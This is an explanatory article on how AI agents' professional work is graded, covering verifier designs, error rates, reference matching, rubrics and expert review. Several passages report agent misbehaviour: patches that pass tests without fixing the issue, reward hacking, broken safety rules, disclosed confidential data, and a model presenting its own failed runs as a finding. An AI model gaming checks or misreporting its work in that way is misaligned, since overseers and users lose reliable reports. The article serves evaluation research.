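# Grading Open-Ended Professional Work with Several Kinds of Verifier in One Task

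## What is graded in professional work, and what a verifier does

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act. This software, usually called a harness, gives the model its instructions, runs the commands it issues and returns the results, so the model can work through many steps without a person stepping in. Since about 2023, researchers have built benchmarks (standard sets of scored assignments) to measure how well agents do work that people do on computers. The newer benchmarks ask for things a client or manager would want, such as a reconciled workbook, a patch to a program, a slide deck, a memo or a changed record in a live system. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,490 assignments from 55 fields of work, lists the difficulty of grading among the main reasons such benchmarks are hard to build, because a correct result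 may be a spreadsheet in one field and a 3D model in the next.

Suppose a company splits shared invoices among its departments using a routine that rounds each share separately. When the routine divides an invoice of €1,000.00 equally among three departments, each share is €333.33, so the total is one cent short. The finance department asks an agent to repair the routine, recompute last month's allocation in the ledger database, prove that the shares always add up to the invoice total, and write a note for finance staff about what changed.

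All of that together is one task: a single assignment with its instructions, its input files and its working environment. The deliverable is what the agent hands over, which in this case means the patched routine, the corrected ledger rows, the proof and the note. The environment state is the contents of the files, databases and applications at a given moment, so there is one state before the agent starts and another when it stops. Between the two lies the trajectory, the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, actions and tool results. A verifier is the program, model or person that decides whether, or how far, the work meets the task's requirements. (Usage varies. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic, for example, speak of a "grader" and a "transcript" where others speak of a verifier and a trajectory.)

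### The verifier as a function of evidence

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, a survey of systems that carry out delegated digital work, write the verifier as a function of five arguments. In slightly simplified notation:

S = V(T, E₀, τ, E₁, O)

T is the task, E₀ the environment state at the start, τ the trajectory, E₁ the environment state at grading, and O the agent's output. S is the assessment, which can be a pass or fail, a score, or a verdict on each requirement. Grading usually happens after the agent stops, but the same function can also run while the agent is still working and return its result to the agent.

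The task supplies the standard for judging the work, but no evidence about the work itself. The other four arguments mean little without that standard. For example, a verifier can tell only from the instructions whether recomputing the month before last was diligent or harmful.

Checking the deliverable is the natural first step. It shows what the note contains and how the patched routine behaves on the inputs tried, but it doesn't prove anything about the ledger. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a simpler example of the same gap, in which a booking agent's last message says the flight is booked, but what counts is whether a reservation exists in the database. Checking the final state settles that, whatever route the agent took. Ignoring the route is mostly a strength, but it means the check can't distinguish correct ledger rows computed by the repaired routine from ones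 the agent typed in by hand.

A verifier can check that last month's rows add up using only the final state. It also needs the initial state to check that the agent left every other month unchanged, and to avoid crediting the agent for rows that were already correct.

The trajectory is the only record of conduct. It can prove that the agent read the allocation policy before changing anything, or that it deleted a table and later restored it, which would leave no trace in a comparison of the two states. As evidence of results it is weaker, since a tool result shows what the environment returned at that point and a later action may have undone it. (The arguments overlap a little, too: a corrected ledger row belongs both to the deliverable and to the final state.)

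Many working verifiers use only some of this evidence. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, studied three existing verifiers that grade agents' work against written criteria. AutoRubric reads the whole trajectory but never opens the delivered files. Archipelago compares the file system before and after the run and extracts the content of the documents that changed. Agent-as-a-Judge finds the files and reads them. A criterion might require the totals in a spreadsheet to be live formulas, not pasted numbers. AutoRubric has to infer this from the commands the agent issued. Archipelago may have lost the information because, as Dücker and colleagues point out, formula structure does not survive when software flattens a file to text. They built a fourth verifier, Gandalf, which works inside the agent's own environment with the same tools and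 a copy of its files, so it can open the workbook and check.

### False passes and false fails

A verifier can go wrong in two directions.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Work meets the requirements | correct pass | false fail |
| Work does not meet the requirements | false pass | correct fail |

If a verifier tests the splitting routine only on a €900.00 invoice for three departments, it will give the old, broken routine a false pass, because shares of €300.00 need no rounding. A false fail can occur if the instructions don't say which department bears the odd cent but the verifier requires Marketing to be charged €333.34. It will then reject a correct repair that charges the cent to Legal.

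How much each error distorts a benchmark depends on how good the agents are. Let p be the share of attempts that are right, a the share of wrong attempts that the verifier accepts, and b the share of right attempts that it rejects. The reported pass rate is then p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a. With a at 5% and b at 10%, agents that are right 10% of the time have a reported pass rate of 13.5%, and a third of those passes are false. Agents that are right 90% of the time have a reported pass rate of 81.5%, and nearly all of the error comes from false fails. With error rates like these, scores are too high on a hard new benchmark and too low on an old one that the best agents have nearly solved. Developers also use the same grades as rewards in training, where a false pass does further harm by reinforcing wrong work.

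### Five kinds of check, and where they came from

Verifiers of professional work use five kinds of check. Reference matching compares the agent's output with a stored correct answer, file or state. State inspection reads the files, databases and applications after the agent has acted and checks whether the required conditions hold. Testing runs the deliverable on chosen inputs and checks whether it behaves as the task requires. Proof checking passes a formal proof to a program such as Lean, which accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules. In rubric grading, a judge (a language model, or an agent built on one) or a human expert decides whether the deliverable meets each criterion on a list, and the criteria are often weighted.

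Exam-style tests of language models mostly needed only reference matching. MMLU, with about 16,000 questions on academic subjects, and GPQA, with about 500 in the hard sciences, score answers by exact match, according to Sun and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks. Exact match works when each question has one short answer, but not for a program, which a competent engineer can write in many ways.

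*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses tests instead. It contains 2,294 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects, each paired with the change that resolved it and the tests that came with that change. For every task, at least one test fails before the change and passes after it, and a median of 51 further tests check that the rest of the program still works. The agent's patch is accepted if all of these tests pass, even if it doesn't resemble the original change. But tests cover only the cases their writers thought of. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a task in which a curve-fitting function in the plotting package seaborn mishandles missing values in either of its two inputs, but the test covers only the case where both inputs have them. The paper also cites earlier work which found that agents could pass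 without fixing the reported problem on 5.3% of the tasks in the Verified subset and 7.7% of those in the Lite subset.

By contrast, many earlier benchmarks for agents that operate websites compared an agent's actions with a recorded sequence, and so failed any agent that reached the goal by another route. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, built working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, and wrote 812 tasks for them. If the request is a question, the verifier compares the agent's answer with a stored one. If the request is to find a page or change something, a program examines the pages and databases. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, extended this approach to whole desktop computers, with 369 tasks that each have their own starting state and evaluation script. They needed 134 different evaluation functions, and argued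 that no single metric can measure such tasks. Even carefully written checks need upkeep, and a later release of the web tasks, WebArena-Verified, has audited tasks and reference answers. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) used this release for its experiments.

In 2025, benchmark designers moved on to work that no script could grade, and used human evaluators. For *GDPval* (2025), professionals from the relevant industries compared an AI deliverable with a human one, as far as possible without knowing which was which. They rated 47.6% of the deliverables from Claude Opus 4.1, the best model of that round, as good as the human's or better. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used freelance projects, and its evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good as the human's.

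Expert comparison is slow and expensive, and it has to be repeated for every new model. With rubrics, experts do their work at the start. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work, 256 experts created the tasks and checked the rubrics and reference solutions. Experts who had not worked on a given task then did 96 of the tasks from scratch, partly to see whether the rubrics were fair, and a tenth of these tasks had a minor fault in the prompt, rubric or data. *AgencyBench* (2026) went a step towards mixing methods by having experts write an executable evaluation script for each of its 138 tasks, as well as the request, the expected files or end states, and the rubric.

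Proof checking has a separate origin in software verification. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) tested current models on 423 problems in Lean, 62 of them about the big-number arithmetic that cryptography relies on. None of the office-work benchmarks named above uses proof checking.

### One kind of check per task, or several

A benchmark can contain several kinds of check even if none of its tasks needs more than one. *OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which tests general agents in consumer, business and workplace settings, assigns checks by category of task. Its harder set has 644 tasks, and a language-model judge grades 614 of them with rubrics. Each rubric item earns full points or none, and a task counts as solved only if every item is met. In 354 of these tasks, the agent talks with a simulated user over several turns while calling tools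 that depend on one another. Another 200 are single-request versions of such tasks, and 60 concern selection, scheduling or allocation. The remaining 30 tasks in the set involve procedures with branches and repetition. A program called VerifyCode reads the complete trajectory and the final observation for each of these and returns a pass or a fail.

Both routes end in a yes or a no, so Shen and colleagues can report a single percentage of tasks solved across the whole set. This suits tasks whose requirements are all of one kind. However, each task has either VerifyCode or a rubric, but not both, so the method cannot fully grade a task that calls for an exact procedure and a clear explanation of it.

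The alternative is a composite verifier, which applies two or more kinds of check to the same task and combines their results. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) uses both designs. It grades programming tasks with hidden tests, which the agent cannot see while it works, and security tasks with a scoring script. It grades each office task with both rule-based checks of files, values and state and a judge with a rubric. It reports no average over the whole suite, on the grounds that scores from such different methods are not comparable. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) gives each individual requirement its own success condition, its own evidence, and either a piece of checking code or a rubric item to decide whether it is met.

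Some benchmarks fall in between. For the airline and banking tasks that *Veritas* (2026) examined, the official verifier can compare the final database with a reference, check for expected tool calls, and search the agent's messages for required information. Each task specifies which of these three checks count. Rubrics alone remain common. Of four recent workspace benchmarks whose graders *VeriHarness* (2026) lists, three use rubrics and the fourth, WorkBuddy Bench, has a composite verifier.

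The invoice assignment needs the composite design. An agent could repair the routine but leave the ledger uncorrected, or correct the ledger but send finance staff a note they cannot follow, and no single kind of check would catch both failures.

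## What a single measure misses in finished work

The clearest way to measure how much one kind of check misses is to grade the same finished work twice, once with the usual check and once by a fuller standard. Researchers have done this for code, office work and freelance projects, and the two results often differ widely.

### Code that passes its tests

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, gave 18 issues (reported problems or requested features) from two large open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent never saw the developers' own tests for these issues, and it passed them 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. The researchers then read 15 of its patches and found that none could go into the project without substantial extra work, even though four had passed every test.

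| Defect | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts lack tests of their own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Defects outside core functionality were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in patches that failed. If that held generally, test results would be almost no help in judging documentation or style, but four patches are too few to show it. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing patch acceptable, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original developers had needed to resolve an issue from scratch. The reviewers did not maintain these projects, and both projects have stricter standards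 than most software.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a stronger study. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

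The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this as a measure of how strict or inconsistent reviewers are and divided each model's merge rate by it, so a model whose patches are accepted 34% of the time scores 50%. The correction seems fair, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to acceptable. After the correction, merge rates were still on average 24.2 percentage points below test scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would have failed review, and a laxer standard that counted any patch rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable gave much the same result.

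Some rejected patches did not resolve the issue or broke other code, and better tests might have caught those. Others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which no test of behaviour would detect. The review was lenient in that the maintainers had instructions to overlook missing tests, the one defect present in all four passing patches of the 2025 study. But it was also harsh, because the agents had a single attempt, while a human developer normally gets to revise a patch after comments. METR therefore does not claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the gap may differ for current models.

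The choice of measure also affected how much progress newer models appeared to make. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of passing patches in the sample rose from 51 to 60, but the share that maintainers would merge hardly changed. Between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the number of passing patches rose only from 60 to 63, and most of the improvement was in code quality. GPT-5 had 61 passing patches, so test scores hardly distinguished it from Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was substantially worse.

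### Broken rules and disclosed information

A maintainer who reads a patch still sees only the deliverable, and an agent can produce an acceptable one by doing something it should not have done. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks, many of them with simulated services such as email, calendars and finance systems. It keeps three records of each run: the trajectory, each service's own log of the requests it received, and a snapshot of the environment afterwards. It uses these to score completion, safety and robustness (here, recovery from temporary service errors). For safety, 86 of the tasks have 125 rules in total, each forbidding an action unless a stated condition holds. A program checks the recorded tool calls and logs against these rules.

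In one of these tasks, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, but the contact list contains three people named Zhang. The agent should ask which one is meant. Nine of the 14 models tested scored zero on all three attempts because they picked one and sent the message. A verifier that checked only whether a notice had been sent would have passed them.

Ye and colleagues tested what a simpler verifier would miss. They gave a language-model judge the full transcript of each run, including every tool call, and the source code of the grading program, but not the service logs or snapshots. In runs by five models, the judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations (44%) and 15 of the 118 robustness failures (13%) that their own pipeline had found. Across all 14 models, it missed 37 of 96 safety violations (39%).

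The judge's errors do not seem to result from missing logs. When Ye and colleagues added the complete logs, the judge missed the same 12 safety violations and one more robustness failure, and it raised two false alarms on 50 clean runs. It had the rule and the relevant record in its input but did not reliably apply the rule to the record, and it sometimes explained away the agent's behaviour. More evidence does not always fix a weak check. The pipeline did better because it executed the rules as code.

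These percentages cover only failures that the pipeline found, so they exclude any that both methods missed. The failures seem to be real. Human reviewers, who did not know which method had flagged a case, agreed with the pipeline on all 12 disputed safety cases and on 13 of the 15 disputed robustness cases.

Confidentiality raises a similar problem, since an answer can be correct and still be one the agent should have withheld. Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025), in *CRMArena-Pro*, separate the two qualities by asking different questions for each. Their benchmark simulates a company's customer database. It has 3,800 queries on 19 kinds of business task, which they score by exact match or by word overlap with a stored answer. Another 480 queries ask for things the agent should not reveal, such as another customer's order details or an unpublished pricing rule, and a judge decides whether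 the agent declined. (So this is not a double grading of the same outputs, as in the studies above.)

On two customer-facing tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best completion score, 38.8%, but it declined only 0.4% of requests for confidential information. None of the nine models declined more than 3%. When Huang and colleagues added an instruction to refuse such requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals rose to 24.2% and its completion score fell to 33.1%. Completion did not fall for every model, since GPT-4o mini went from no refusals to 62.9% and its completion score stayed at 8.5%. These models are now old, but the reason for keeping two scores still holds. Some of the confidential requests are ordinary tasks when an employee makes them. A sales manager may ask for figures on the company's sales cycle but a customer may not, and an accuracy check would mark the same answer right in both cases.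 A refusal rate alone would be no better, because an agent that declined everything would score 100%.

### Acceptance by an expert or a client

The maintainers in the 2026 study judged whether they would accept the work into the project. Two of the benchmarks introduced earlier apply much the same standard to other occupations.

*GDPval* has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and its published comparisons use 220 of them. Its experts rank two or more unlabelled deliverables at a time, though the blinding is imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Ranking lets the experts consider structure, style and relevance without anyone having to write criteria for these qualities beforehand. This probably affected the 2025 results. Claude Opus 4.1, the top model, was particularly strong on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was particularly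 strong on accuracy, so a check limited to calculations and instructions might well have reversed their order.

OpenAI also trained an automated grader to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. This five-point gap does not show whether the grader's errors cancel out across comparisons. If the grader systematically favors one kind of work, its win rates will be wrong however many comparisons it makes.

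The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects. Three human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept each AI deliverable, and the majority decides. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that work could satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. In about 400 evaluations, 45.6% of the AI deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files, and 14.8% were inconsistent from one file to the next (many had more than one fault). A program could find most of the corrupted files, but it would be little help in judging a childlike drawing or a robotic voice-over.

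At launch the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. Less than a year later, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, with better supporting software as well as better models. Human grading had become expensive, so the Center built an automated judge, an agent that opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center tuned the judge's threshold on four earlier models, until its overall acceptance rate matched the human rate of 3.3%. It then tried the judge on two models that had played no part in the tuning:

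| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

One of GPT-5.5's deliverables shows how such errors can arise. The brief asked for a floor plan and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture from an image generator, and the 3D model it should have been rendered from was untextured and malformed. Anyone who opens the 3D file can see this, but the Center for AI Safety points out that agents, and therefore judges built on them, are still bad at operating professional software. The new set-up may also have contributed, though the Center does not test this. A critic agent reviewed each deliverable and sent it back until it passed, which could leave mainly the faults that an AI reviewer misses.

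Expert acceptance comes closer than a test suite to measuring what the work is for, but it also misses things. In the original study, evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes judging projects that had taken professionals an average of 28.9 hours. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence because nearly everything failed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of the deliverables would agree about 95% of the time. Comparisons between two AI deliverables are a better guide. Evaluators chose among three verdicts and agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance. METR's maintainers could not run the tests while reviewing, and a client who sees only the finished files cannot know that the agent emailed the wrong Zhang while doing the work.

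In the most recent comparison, *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models work that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded it as they would a colleague's. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

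A model may miss the items that make the rest of its work usable. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the token budget (the limit on how much a model may write) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Such a report could earn credit for its code and presentation and still mislead anyone who relied on it. An earlier Epoch AI experiment, *How close is AI to taking my job*, gave no partial credit. It counted a task as complete only if the researcher would want to use the result in practice, so an agent that transferred part of an article to a new website and bungled the footnotes got nothing.

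No work in the 2026 test was acceptable, partly because of how the tasks were selected. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch has now partly automated that step.

### The case for a single measure, and when it is enough

Despite these gaps, there are good reasons to rely on one measure. Tests run quickly, need no reviewers, and apply the same standard to new models as to old ones. For *GDPval*, three experts graded each of three samples per task, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison takes more than an hour, so grading one model takes about 2,000 hours of professional time if the experts make each comparison separately. Experts are also inconsistent, as the maintainers showed when they rejected a third of the patches that their own projects had merged. In training, a test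 provides a reward for every attempt immediately, and the model can't earn more by flattering a grader.

The argument from comparability is the weakest of these. Test scores from different years are comparable as test scores, but the rise from 51 to 60 passing patches was not a rise in usable work. The training argument is stronger, but training also gives a reason not to rely on tests alone. METR warned in 2025 that optimising for tests may encourage reward hacking (raising the score without doing the job) and yield no matching gain in productivity. Documentation and style might improve as a by-product, but the test reward doesn't measure them.

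Cost is a serious objection, though it tells only against using the expensive measure everywhere. METR's maintainers covered 19% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, and that was enough to show how misleading the test score could be. A designer who wants one number for training or for a leaderboard can also compute it from several checks. Ye and colleagues do so with the formula

score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness),

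in which safety is 0 if the agent broke any rule.

Whether one measure is enough depends on the decision it has to support. A failed test is usually enough to reject a patch. When maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 issues, they found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. Tests can be too strict elsewhere, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that this is because developers write them to validate one particular change. Still, it makes little sense to pay an expert to read patches that have already failed the tests.

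A single measure can also be enough for ranking. The Remote Labor Index judge overstated acceptance by a factor of two or three, but its ranking of the models was close to the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean an identical order). A developer could reasonably use the judge to pick the better of two models, but a company deciding whether to stop hiring freelancers needs the actual acceptance rate, which the judge overstates. The ranking also calls for some caution because it covers only a handful of models.

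A single measure can be enough when the other qualities of the work don't matter or there is nothing else to inspect. A script that will be deleted after converting one file needs no documentation. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, the output is a text response in about 90% of APEX-Agents tasks. If the agent changes nothing else, a good rubric for the text can cover the whole result.

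Leaving a quality out of a score can appear to make no difference when the runs didn't test that quality. Ye and colleagues recomputed their scores with weights on robustness from zero to a half, and the ranking by average score barely changed. But they had injected no service errors into those runs, and by their definition an agent that meets no injected errors gets full marks for robustness, so the term could not have separated the models. When they made the simulated services fail at random, most models still passed about as many tasks at least once in three attempts, but the share they passed on all three attempts fell by as much as 24 percentage points.

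## Matching an output against a reference

In reference matching, a program extracts the answer from the agent's output, normalises it, compares it with the stored reference and assigns credit. Each step is a design choice, as Xin (2026) points out in *Where the Verifier Fails*, and each can produce a wrong grade.

Extracting the answer is trivial when the task specifies which cell or file it goes in. For free text, designers usually tell the agent to put its answer at the end, after a phrase such as "Final answer:", and search for that phrase with a pattern. The search may find no answer or two answers. *AutoVerifier* (2026), a rule-based matcher for short answers, abstains if it finds conflicting final values or an expression it can't parse.

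Normalisation removes differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces, capital letters, thousands separators and date formats. It has to preserve differences in meaning. A program that strips currency symbols, for example, will wrongly match €12,400 with $12,400.

### Strings and numbers

The strictest comparison requires two strings to be identical. A designer can also store a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a string or file. Sun and colleagues offer task authors this option among others. A hash keeps the answer out of the grading code, but changing one character produces an unrelated fingerprint, so near misses get no credit.

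For numbers, the usual alternative is a tolerance. If x is the agent's value and r the reference, the matcher accepts x when

|x − r| ≤ ε (absolute tolerance), or |x − r| / |r| ≤ δ (relative tolerance).

A relative tolerance suits measurements and estimates, but it can accept wrong counts and amounts of money. Xin tested a matcher with δ = 0.0001 on answers that were off by one. It rejected them all when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted them all from 10,000 upwards. The same tolerance would miss the bug in the invoice routine, because €999.99 differs from €1,000.00 by only 0.001%.

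*ROAM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that explore and act in 3D scenes, allows an error in distance of 2 metres or 20%, whichever is larger. People who estimated from colour images alone met the benchmark's default tolerances in 110 of 120 judgments, which is some evidence that the limits are fair. If a task asks for several quantities, the designer also has to decide how their errors combine. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), whose agents take measurements with laboratory instruments, divides each error d by its own tolerance ε and keeps the worst result:

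e = max(d₁/ε₁, d₂/ε₂, …)

The answer passes only if e ≤ 1, so an excellent reading of one quantity can't compensate for a poor reading of another.

### Tables and sets

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the whole procedure to large tables. In each of its 200 tasks, an agent searches the web to fill in a table with given columns. One task is to list every Taylor Swift concert from 2010 to May 2025, and its reference has 533 rows. The verifier gives zero if it can't read the output as a table with the right columns. Otherwise it normalises the text, pairs the agent's rows with the reference rows by a key column (the date, for the concerts), and compares the cells using a rule chosen for each column. For example, country names must match exactly, while a language-model judge decides whether two venue names refer to the same place.

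Credit then depends on how far the two sets of rows, or of cells, overlap. If the agent's table has A items, the reference has R, and M of them match, then

precision = M/A, recall = M/R, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2M/(A + R).

Wrong extra items lower precision, and missing items lower recall. The same formulas work for any list whose order doesn't matter.

Suppose the finance department asks for last month's allocated cost and last posting date for each department:

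| Department | Reference total | Reference date | Agent's total | Agent's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | €12,400 | 31 March 2026 | €12,400.00 | 2026-03-31 |
| Legal | €8,050 | 30 March 2026 | €8,000 | 30 March 2026 |
| Sales | €20,000 | 31 March 2026 | €20,300 | 31 March 2026 |
| IT | €5,600 | 28 March 2026 | missing | missing |

The reference has 12 cells in 4 rows and the agent's table has 9 cells in 3 rows, counting department names as cells. The Legal total is off by 0.6% and the Sales total by 1.5%.

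| Rule | Matching cells | Cell F1 | Matching rows | Row F1 | Whole table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw strings | 5 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | fail |
| Normalised, exact totals | 7 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.29 | fail |
| Normalised, totals within 1% | 8 | 0.76 | 2 | 0.57 | fail |

The tolerance doubles the row score, because a row whose other cells were already right now counts as correct, but it raises the cell score much less. With the tolerance, the same table scores 0, 0.57 or 0.76, depending on whether the designer gives credit by table, row or cell. These results don't justify the tolerance, since in a ledger the missing €50 is an error.

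The unit of credit matters just as much on real tasks. The best system that Wong and colleagues tested, a team of agents built on OpenAI's o3, had a cell F1 of 57.3% and a row F1 of 37.8%, but got only 5.1% of tables entirely right. People working alone on 20 of the tasks scored 82.4%, 69.2% and 20% on the same three measures.

Whole-table credit is also very sensitive to errors by the matcher. The English tables hold about 939 values on average. If each correct value had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrongly rejected, a perfect table of that size would pass only 39% of the time. Wong and colleagues report that their verifier agrees with human graders about 98% of the time, after they revised tasks on which the two disagreed. That agreement is high, but not high enough to make a whole-table failure conclusive.

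### Three-dimensional shapes

For a part made with computer-aided design (CAD) software, the reference is another solid. The most common measure is intersection over union, the volume the two solids share divided by the volume they cover together:

IoU = volume(A ∩ B) / volume(A ∪ B)

Other measures sample points on both surfaces. Chamfer distance averages the distance from each surface's points to the nearest points on the other surface, then adds the two averages. Some versions square the distances first. A surface F-score takes the share of each surface's points that lie within a set distance of the other surface, then combines the two shares as F1 does. Hausdorff distance is the largest nearest-point distance in either direction, so it shows the worst local discrepancy, as *TraceCAD* (2026) notes.

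Measures that average over a whole part can nearly ignore a fault that makes it useless. Take a plate of 100 × 100 × 10 mm whose only bolt hole, 6 mm wide, is in the wrong place. Its IoU with the correct plate is 0.994. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DrawScore*, derive how quickly such errors fade. An error of size s on a part of size L affects the score in proportion to

(s/L)^(k+q),

where k is 3 if the measure averages over a solid, 2 over a surface and 1 over lines. The exponent q is 1 if the penalty grows with distance and 0 if it levels off. Halving the size of the error therefore divides its effect by eight for IoU and for Chamfer distance, and by four for the surface F-score. Chen and colleagues compare the lines of three engineering drawings of each part instead, so the effect only halves.

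Chen and colleagues used both measures to score 1,188 parts made by CAD agents. Of the 1,007 parts with an IoU of at least 0.95, 18.9% scored below 0.95 on the drawings. Only 1.2% of the parts that scored at least 0.95 on the drawings had an IoU below 0.95. A score of 0.95 may not mean the same thing on both scales, but the low-scoring parts they inspected did contain local errors.

Shapes need normalising too, since a correct part may be rotated or shifted. *CADBench* (2026) tries four ways of aligning the two solids and keeps the one with the highest IoU. Normalisation can also hide a fault. According to *CADMAGEDDON* (2026), the BenchCAD-2 benchmark scales each shape to its own bounding box before comparing volumes, so a part of the right shape but the wrong size would lose no marks. The same benchmark bases 20% of the score on how closely the numbers of bodies, through-holes and cavities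 match, which would catch a missing bolt hole but not a misplaced one.

### Correct answers in an unexpected form

Rule-based matchers err mostly by rejecting correct work. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. It also cites measurements in which such matchers accepted 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35–58% in general science. The causes are often trivial. Xin rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four widely used matchers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one matcher, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Real answers don't contain these variations in the same proportions, so these figures don't measure how much the matchers distort benchmark results. Matchers can also fail because of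 how an answer is structured. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement*, a model found all ten integers in a solution but wrote them as two separate groups, which the matching library Math-Verify failed to match.

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured how this affects model scores. They ran 36 open-weight models on 15 tasks, asked each model to end with "Final answer:" and its answer, and graded the responses in two ways. The pattern-based method searched for that phrase and compared what followed with the reference by exact match, word overlap or Math-Verify, depending on the task. The other method used a small text classifier with 210 million parameters, trained on about a million examples to decide whether an answer to a given question matches the reference. A larger language model supplied the correct labels, and 11 people who checked 3,212 of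 them agreed with 97.5%.

The pattern-based method gave the right verdict on 88.8% of multiple-choice answers, 73.0% of answers drawn from a passage and 87.3% of mathematical answers. The trained matcher reached 97.7%, 89.2% and 93.9%. Its training labels came from the same labeller as the test labels, which gives it some advantage, but the labeller made too few errors to explain gaps of 7 to 16 points.

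The failures had different causes in different models. Llama-3 70B lost 30.4 points in mathematics, 29.0 of them because the program couldn't find the model's answers. On passage questions, the program found every answer from Gemma-3 27B, but the model still lost 28.7 points because the comparison step rejected answers, often for being too wordy. Using the trained matcher only when extraction failed therefore helped little on passage questions, raising accuracy from 73.0% to 75.2%. The errors also changed the models' rankings. On multiple-choice tasks, pattern matching moved Qwen-3 32B down about 18 places and Gemma-3 4B up about 6.

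Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, tested the graders directly. They collected questions from 41 sources, had 22 models answer them, and had at least two people label each response they used. The benchmark has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response, so guessing scores 50%.

| Type of answer | Math-Verify (rules) | gpt-oss-120b (general model) | CompassVerifier-32B (trained grader) |
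|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 85.6% | 98.0% | 94.2% |
| Expression | 75.6% | 94.8% | 89.8% |
| Multiple choice | 55.0% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| Text | 51.6% | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| All | 67.0% | 95.9% | 92.6% |

Math-Verify was built for mathematics, so its near-chance results on text mainly show the effect of using a matcher outside its purpose. The models were weaker on some kinds of answers, including those with several values in a different order and equations that needed simplifying. They also depended heavily on the reference, and Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9% without it.

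Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five strong models had split three to two. On this set, gpt-oss-120b and CompassVerifier-32B both scored 87.9%, and Math-Verify scored 76.0%. Because 709 of the responses are wrong, a grader that rejected everything would score 70.9%, only 5.1 percentage points below Math-Verify.

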